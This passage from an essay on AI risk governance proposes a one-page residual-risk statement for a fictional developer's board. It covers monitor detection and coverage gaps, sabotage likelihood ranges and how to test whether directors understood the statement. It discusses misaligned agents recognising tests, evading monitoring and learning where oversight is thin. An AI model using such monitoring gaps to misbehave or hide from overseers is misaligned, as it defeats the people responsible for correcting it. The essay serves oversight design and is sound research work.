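The old faults in safety cases have also persisted. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already criticised safety cases for excessive detail, reliance on outside consultants and audits that checked only the paperwork. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice. A company that adopts Haddon-Cave's rules for a short, readable document will still need someone to look for reasons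 it might be wrong.

### What carries over to misaligned AI?

Aviation's numerical limits are the hardest part of its approach to apply to AI. The one-in-a-billion limit began with a measured accident rate, and no such rate exists for catastrophes caused by misaligned models. More testing would not fully solve this problem, because a misaligned model might behave well because it recognises a test, whereas a rubber seal erodes in the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The FAA's methods also offer little help with a system that might deliberately cause harm, since its definition of the external events that manufacturers must consider excludes sabotage.

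The FAA's approach to hazards it can't quantify is more useful. For example, it thinks nobody can estimate the probability of the many situations in which passengers might have to evacuate, so for some emergency equipment it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. It also thinks calculating the probability of crew mistakes is infeasible, and asks manufacturers to show that a crew would notice a warning and have time to act on it. An AI developer could similarly promise its board that no agent can change the code that trains its successor without a person's approval. A director can ask an outside tester to check that promise, and it is much easier to check than an estimate of 1 in 5,000.

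A limit agreed beforehand carries over better, because a board doesn't need accident records to decide how much risk it would accept. It does need a rule for very uncertain estimates. Almost any sensible limit would fall within the earlier range for sabotage, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. The cautious rule would be to compare the top of the range with the limit, and to restrict what the model can do until better evidence brings the top below the limit. Some developers would find this intolerably strict, since it could block a safe model. But otherwise a company could benefit from its own ignorance by choosing a convenient figure from the middle of the range.

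The company also shouldn't choose the limit alone. Britain's limits followed a public inquiry and a consultation, and astronauts can refuse to fly. Most people a misaligned model might harm could not refuse the risk, which is a good reason for legislators or regulators to set the limit.

An organization can name who is responsible for a risk without a record of past failures. Anthropic's policy already does this in part by making the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for the final decision. But a chief executive is also responsible for revenue and release dates, and the Columbia board wanted those duties separated from the power to waive a safety requirement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could provide that separation if the policy required its approval for every risk report, rather than only when a decision depends heavily on the dangers that other developers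 already pose.

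## What should a residual-risk statement contain, and how can one check that it was understood?

Once a board has agreed how much risk it will accept, it needs a statement it can compare with that limit. Suppose a fictional developer, Dunmore AI, wants its staff to use a new AI agent for six months to write code, analyse data and run tests of hacking skill. Its monitor is the one from the earlier example, which examines 60% of a million sessions a month and flags 90% of the harmful sessions it examines. Dunmore might send its directors a paragraph like this:

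> After extensive testing, we assess the risk from misalignment as very low but not negligible. We have several layers of robust safeguards, including a monitor that caught 90% of planted attacks. Outside experts have reviewed our assessment, and we have taken their views into account. We will keep watching the situation closely, and we are confident that the benefits of using the agent outweigh the remaining risk.

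Dunmore could defend every sentence of this, but its directors would not learn from it that 40% of sessions go unexamined, or that one of the outside experts thinks the risk could be far above the board's limit.

### A statement that fits on one page

With the same invented facts, Dunmore could send this instead:

| Question | Dunmore's answer |
|---|---|
| What do you have to decide? | Whether staff may use the agent from 1 January to 30 June. Option A covers coding, data analysis and hacking tests. Option B leaves out the hacking tests, which would delay a security product by about two months. Option C is not to use the agent, which would also cost us about $20 million in extra staff time. |
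| How likely is a catastrophe? | A misaligned agent could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Over the six months, this is extremely unlikely under option A (about 10 in 100,000, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 100) and under option B (about 2 in 100,000, from 1 to 5). Your limit is 10 in 100,000. The top of the range for option A is ten times that limit. |
| How likely is serious damage to our own systems? | Damage costing us more than $10 million is very unlikely under option A (about 500 in 100,000, from 100 to 2,000) and under option B (about 200 in 100,000, from 50 to 800). Your limit is 1,000 in 100,000. |
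| How good is the evidence? | Weak, and the true risk could be higher than these ranges. Nobody has records of such events. The ranges cover the separate estimates of five specialists, two of them from outside the company. |
| What don't we monitor? | Of every 100 harmful sessions, we expect our monitor to flag 54, examine and miss 6, and never examine 40. This is an average. We examine every coding session and a quarter of data sessions, but only 1 in 500 hacking tests. |
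| Which assumption would do most damage if it were false? | That real attacks resemble the 300 we planted to test the monitor. If real ones are much harder to spot, the monitor might flag only 18 in 100, and all the ranges above would be too low. |
| Who disagrees? | We asked two outside reviewers and could not edit their comments. One accepts our ranges. The other thinks the chance of a catastrophe under option A could be 500 in 100,000, because the agent may have recognised our tests. |
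| What has changed since July? | The hacking tests are a new use. Testers found eight ways past the monitor, and we have fixed six. Until we fix the others, the agent will have no access to our most sensitive systems. We raised the top of the range for a catastrophe from 20 to 100 in 100,000 because we trust our tests less, not because an agent has misbehaved. |
| What would make us stop? | The head of security will suspend the agent the same day if a reviewer confirms that it deliberately tried to cause damage or avoid monitoring, or if the monitor flags fewer than 80 of 100 new planted attacks. Only you can allow it to restart. |

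Dunmore's limit for a catastrophe is 10 in 100,000 over six months, which matches the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year that Britain's workplace safety regulator has proposed for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If the board compares the top of each range with its limits, it will refuse option A and can accept option B. A careful director would first ask the dissenting reviewer for an estimate for option B, because Dunmore reports the reviewer's estimate only for option A.

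The board could also ask for a fourth option, since the owner of a risk can spend more to reduce it, as Feakins and colleagues note. Dunmore examines about 200 of its 100,000 hacking tests a month, so the directors might ask what it would cost to examine all of them.

Anthropic already requires some of these elements. Under its policy, risk reports must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report, and in a full external review the reviewers must explain where they disagree and whether the redacted text matters to the disagreement. The policy's list of required contents doesn't include a numerical likelihood or conditions for suspending a model. It also matters where a report states its main assumptions. Dunmore puts its most dangerous assumption on the only page that every director will read. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic says that its models may have stronger covert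 capabilities than it believes. This is the first of four limitations in a section that starts on page 67.

The page would be less useful to a regulator than to Dunmore's own board, because another developer might choose quite different limits. Ziosi and colleagues say the field has not yet worked out how developers can apply such limits consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

### How well tested is each part?

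In the table below, "tested in a similar setting" means that researchers tried something like the listed item on people judging an AI system or officials judging security decisions. "Supported by analogy" means that the support comes from experiments on other subjects, established practice in other industries, or lessons from accidents.

| Element | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One page instead of a long report | Tested in a similar setting | Developers and compliance experts wrote better recommendations about AI systems |
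| The decision and its options | Untested | None found |
| Likelihood as a number | Tested in a similar setting | Security officials became more cautious, though mostly with much larger chances |
| A word with its range beside it | Supported by analogy | Members of the public reading climate and intelligence reports |
| The board's limit beside the estimate | Supported by analogy | British safety regulation |
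| Quality of the evidence | Tested in a similar setting | Security officials took it into account when judging decisions |
| What the monitor misses, as counts | Supported by analogy | Doctors and lawyers interpreting test results |
| The most damaging assumption | Supported by analogy | The slide about Columbia's wing |
| Reviewers' disagreement | Untested | Experiments measured its effect on credibility, not on decisions |
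| What has changed | Supported by analogy | NASA's shifting definition of an engine failure |
| What would trigger a halt | Untested | None found |

Nobody has tested the whole page, and elements that work separately may compete for a director's attention when they appear together. The wording also depends on experiments about other subjects. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* reports an experiment on eye protection and COVID-19 in which people reacted the same way to "quality" and "certainty" of evidence but found "quality" slightly easier to understand. Dunmore therefore asks how good the evidence is, rather than how certain it is. Dunmore also prints a best estimate with each range because van der Bles and colleagues found that readers trusted the figures less when they saw only the two ends.

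### Informing the board instead of persuading it

Dunmore wants its board to say yes. Its managers may have a release date to meet, and they will write the statement. Blastland and colleagues (2020) proposed five rules for communicators who want to help people decide without pushing them towards a particular choice:

- inform, don't persuade
- give the benefits and the harms, without pretending that weak and strong evidence are equal
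- disclose uncertainties
- state the quality of the evidence
- correct likely misunderstandings in advance

Dunmore follows the last rule by explaining that the monitor never examines 40 of every 100 harmful sessions, which prevents the likely misreading of "90% detection".

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the five rules together. In one experiment, 1,034 British adults read about plans for a new nuclear power station. Half read a persuasive text based on government policy documents, and half read a version edited to follow the rules. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the trustworthiness of the edited version at 4.92 and the persuasive text at 4.70. They also rated the unnamed producers of the edited version higher, at 4.63 compared with 4.35.

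But although people who read the persuasive text trusted it less, they were more willing to support the power station. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced one lowered it. Either way, a developer that cares mainly about approval has a reason to choose persuasion and accept a small loss of trust.

The other experiment compared a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines with a balanced one, and found no significant difference in average trust or in willingness to be vaccinated. In both experiments, people sceptical about the subject trusted the balanced version more. In the vaccine experiment, the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive version slightly more. A reassuring summary may therefore work least well on sceptical directors.

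A residual-risk statement is fairer if it gives both the chance that a harm will happen and the chance that it won't, as Dunmore does with its 54 flagged sessions and 46 unflagged ones. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues advise writers to give only the chance of harm, because positive wording may encourage risk-taking. But wording chosen to make readers careful is still persuasion, which would suit a safety campaign but in a board paper would replace one bias with another.

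Managers can still recommend an option, but they should do so in a separate document that directors read after the statement. Someone with no stake in the release could also check the statement against the five rules. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* turns them into a checklist for research that makes policy recommendations, and a company could adapt it. But a checklist won't reveal that a company chose specialists who suited it or left out a bad test result. To catch these problems, the board needs outside reviewers who have seen the evidence and whose comments the company can't change. When that isn't possible, reviewers can at least disclose the company's influence, as Jurkovic and colleagues did when they reported making minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

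### What critics could say against it

Nine answers and dozens of numbers are a lot for one page. When Kerr and colleagues rewrote the vaccine text to follow the five rules, it grew from 289 words to 542, and readers said it took slightly more effort to read. They reported understanding it about as well as the original, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. Dunmore could shorten its statement by moving smaller harms to an appendix, and a hurried director could read only the first three rows and the row on disagreement. A company with four catastrophic risks would need four such pages, about the length of Anthropic's existing summary of findings.

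Lawyers may worry more about the numbers. If a catastrophe happened, a plaintiff could quote Dunmore's "about 2 in 100,000" in court, and a jury might not accept that unlikely events sometimes happen. Noel Brewer's chapter in the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011) describes a style of disclosure that avoids this problem. The company "just says it", in language that is hard to understand, and so meets its legal duty. Brewer recommends this only if you want "to make your lawyers happy".

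Legal caution is reasonable, but vague wording may not protect the company much. If Dunmore wrote "very low" while its specialists' emails gave a chance of 1 in 1,000, it could appear to be hiding their estimate. California and New York make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company would probably be safer giving an honest range, provided it kept each specialist's original estimate and reasoning. Numbers could also expose directors who approve a risk above their own limit, which may make them uncomfortable but is one purpose of the limit.

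The statement could also help an attacker, or the agent itself. A misaligned agent that read "We examine only 1 in 500 hacking tests" would learn where to misbehave. Dunmore should leave this figure out of the public version, keep the board's copy on systems its agents can't read, and not ask an agent to draft it. Sending the full statement to a dozen directors adds little to the danger of a leak. By comparison, Anthropic promises in its policy to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. In the public version, Dunmore could follow another of Anthropic's rules and acknowledge each redaction, with a brief reason where possible.

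A harder problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Dunmore's "about 10 in 100,000" is little more than an informed guess, but directors may treat it as the truth and adjust it only slightly for the weak evidence. Like the confidence figures that Barrett and colleagues calculated, Dunmore's estimates are probably more useful for comparing options than as absolute values. The conclusion that option B is less risky than option A is more reliable than either figure.

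Dunmore reduces anchoring in two ways. Its directors set their limits before they saw any estimate, and it prints the dissenting reviewer's figure, which is 50 times its own best estimate. Leaving out the best estimate might reduce anchoring further but could also lose some trust, and nobody has tested which effect matters more to a board.

An expected loss can look small even when it includes a chance of catastrophe. Suppose that serious damage to Dunmore's systems would cost $30 million and a catastrophe $5 billion. With the best estimates for option A, the expected loss is 0.005 × $30 million plus 0.0001 × $5 billion, or $650,000. A large company would hardly notice that sum, but $500,000 of it comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $5 billion and might kill people outside the company.

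For this reason, Dunmore gives the two harms separate rows and separate limits. Barrett and colleagues suggest similar wording for a safety case, in which the developer claims that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is at most a stated percentage. But if the threshold is 50 deaths, such a claim treats 51 deaths and 5 million deaths alike. If the specialists think 5 million deaths are possible, that outcome needs its own row.

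### Asking questions with right answers

Dunmore can't find out whether its directors understood the statement by asking them. Julie Downs, who wrote the FDA guide's chapter on evaluation, warns that people often don't realise what they don't know, and that they may give the answer they think the questioner wants. She recommends testing what they actually know. Dunmore could ask:

| Question | Right answer | Misreading it would reveal |
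|---|---|---|
| Of 100 harmful sessions, how many would the monitor fail to flag? | 46 | Thinking that 90% detection leaves only 10 |
| Could the chance of a catastrophe under option A be above your limit? | Yes, ten times above it or more | Reading only the best estimate |
| Does weak evidence mean the risk is probably smaller? | No | Confusing confidence with likelihood |
| Why did the top of the range rise? | The company trusts its tests less | Assuming that an agent misbehaved |
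| Next month, the monitor flags 98% of a set of easier attacks. Is the company safer? | Not necessarily | Taking any higher percentage as good news |

Directors can't copy the first and last answers from the page, so these two questions are better tests of understanding than the others.

One can also ask the reader to explain the risk back, as doctors do with patients. A director could describe option A to a colleague who hasn't seen the statement, and the colleague would write down the harm, its likelihood and what the monitor misses. If the colleague gets these wrong, either the director misunderstood them or Dunmore explained them badly.

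Senior people may resent taking a test, so it would help to collect the answers anonymously and treat them as a test of the document. If four out of nine directors think that only ten harmful sessions get through, Dunmore should rewrite that row. The FDA guide also says that an organisation should revise or stop using a message that doesn't work.

Downs divides evaluation into three parts. One is formative evaluation, which happens while the writers are still choosing the content and format. Bogucka and colleagues did this for their AI impact card, holding three focus groups with 12 people before they settled on a design. Dunmore could ask a few retired directors to read a draft and think aloud, which would cost very little.

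Process evaluation checks whether the message reaches people as its writers intended. Downs gives the example of teachers who weaken a health lesson by changing it to suit their pupils. At Dunmore, the chief executive might introduce the statement by telling the board there is nothing to worry about, and someone would have to attend the meeting to find out.

Outcome evaluation measures whether the message worked. The best method is a randomised trial, because people who choose to read something may differ from those who don't. Downs gives the example of diners who order from the children's menu, who probably drink fewer martinis, but not because of the menu. Similarly, directors who read the technical appendix may ask better questions because they were more careful to begin with. McCormack, Lefebvre and colleagues (2016) compared several versions of the FDA's warnings in a randomised trial,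 reported in *Consumer Understanding, Preferences, and Responses to Different Versions of Drug Safety Messages*.

A single company has too few directors for a trial, but it could ask them the same questions before and after they read the statement. Downs considers this better than nothing if the questions are good.

### A decision maker's account of what they understand

A director might answer all five questions correctly and still not understand why the safety case should hold. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that decision makers set out their understanding in writing. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but developers now work under great time pressure, and AI models can write a coherent safety case that nobody fully understands.

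In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. The claim covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. For each of these, the decision maker has to show five abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues designed tests for them, including these:

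| Ability | What the decision maker does | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Traces how the main claims follow from the evidence | With the safety case closed, work out how bad code could lead to harm |
| Explain | Puts the argument in their own words | Write a page for a production-line worker, who then answers questions about it |
| Predict | Says what would follow from a change | Write down what would happen if the reviewers had half as much capacity, before an expert gives the answer |
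| Challenge | Looks for weaknesses | Find the two or three errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
| Revise | Says how the case would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

The decision maker also keeps a register of what they don't understand. For each entry, they record how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. A Dunmore director might write that they don't know how the agent's neural network works, and that this doesn't matter because they need only the test results. They might also write that they can't tell whether the planted attacks resemble real ones. The decision depends on that, so they must learn more, explain why they can rely on someone else's judgement, or decline to decide.

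The register seems especially useful to people without technical training because they can admit ignorance without disqualifying themselves. They must also say whom they are trusting, and why. That can be difficult in a large company, where the chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain deserves trust.

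A 12-week trial applied the method to an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Four team members played safety specialists and decision makers, and writing the statements made them notice gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. One recorded that they knew only what role the figures for safeguard performance played, although the decision depended on those figures. The same person was uneasy that the argument looked so complete.

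But nobody has taken the tests, not even the team that designed them, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. The team had also not yet written a test of the ability to revise for the safety argument. The tests would take a lot of time, since one alone lasts 90 minutes. A board might reasonably start with the register, which a director could fill in on one page before voting. Directors would have to write it without an AI model's help, or it could become another coherent document that nobody understands.

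### A trial with directors and officials

A university could test Dunmore's statement on about 200 company directors, regulatory officials and senior legislative staff. This is feasible, since earlier experiments recruited 407 national security officials and 133 Dutch judges and lawyers. The university could find directors through professional institutes and executive courses.

Half of the participants would get the one-page statement, and the other half a conventional four-page summary of the same facts. Dunmore's vague paragraph would not be a fair comparison because it contains less information.

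Everyone would read about two fictional agents, in random order. The first has good evidence, and its whole range is below the board's limit. The second's best estimate is also below the limit, but its evidence is weak and the top of its range is far above the limit. The researchers would tell participants to compare the top of each range with the limit, then approve, restrict or refuse each agent. A good statement should lead more people to approve the first agent and restrict or refuse the second. People would refuse both if the statement only frightened them, or approve both if it only reassured them. With only one agent, the researchers couldn't distinguish better judgement from greater caution.

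Participants would also answer comprehension questions and record a two-minute explanation of each risk. People who didn't know which version a participant had read would score the explanations, as Bogucka and colleagues arranged for their emails. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask some of the questions again.

With 100 people in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in understanding as large as the one fact boxes achieved in their strictest test. It would have a similar chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people who judge both agents correctly. The researchers could also ask a random half of each group to fill in the register before deciding. This would give the first evidence on whether filling it in helps, without adding participants.

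The people who designed the statement should not run the trial. If an AI developer pays for the trial, the researchers need a guarantee that they can publish any result. They should also register the questions and the correct decisions in advance, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards.

Real boards decide together and can question the specialists, so a second stage could put participants into groups of five with an expert on call. Two hundred people would make 40 groups, enough to detect a large difference between the versions but not a modest one. Because no director in the trial would have a bonus or a release date at stake, the results would show whether directors can understand the statement, but not whether they would act on it when refusing a release would cost their company money.
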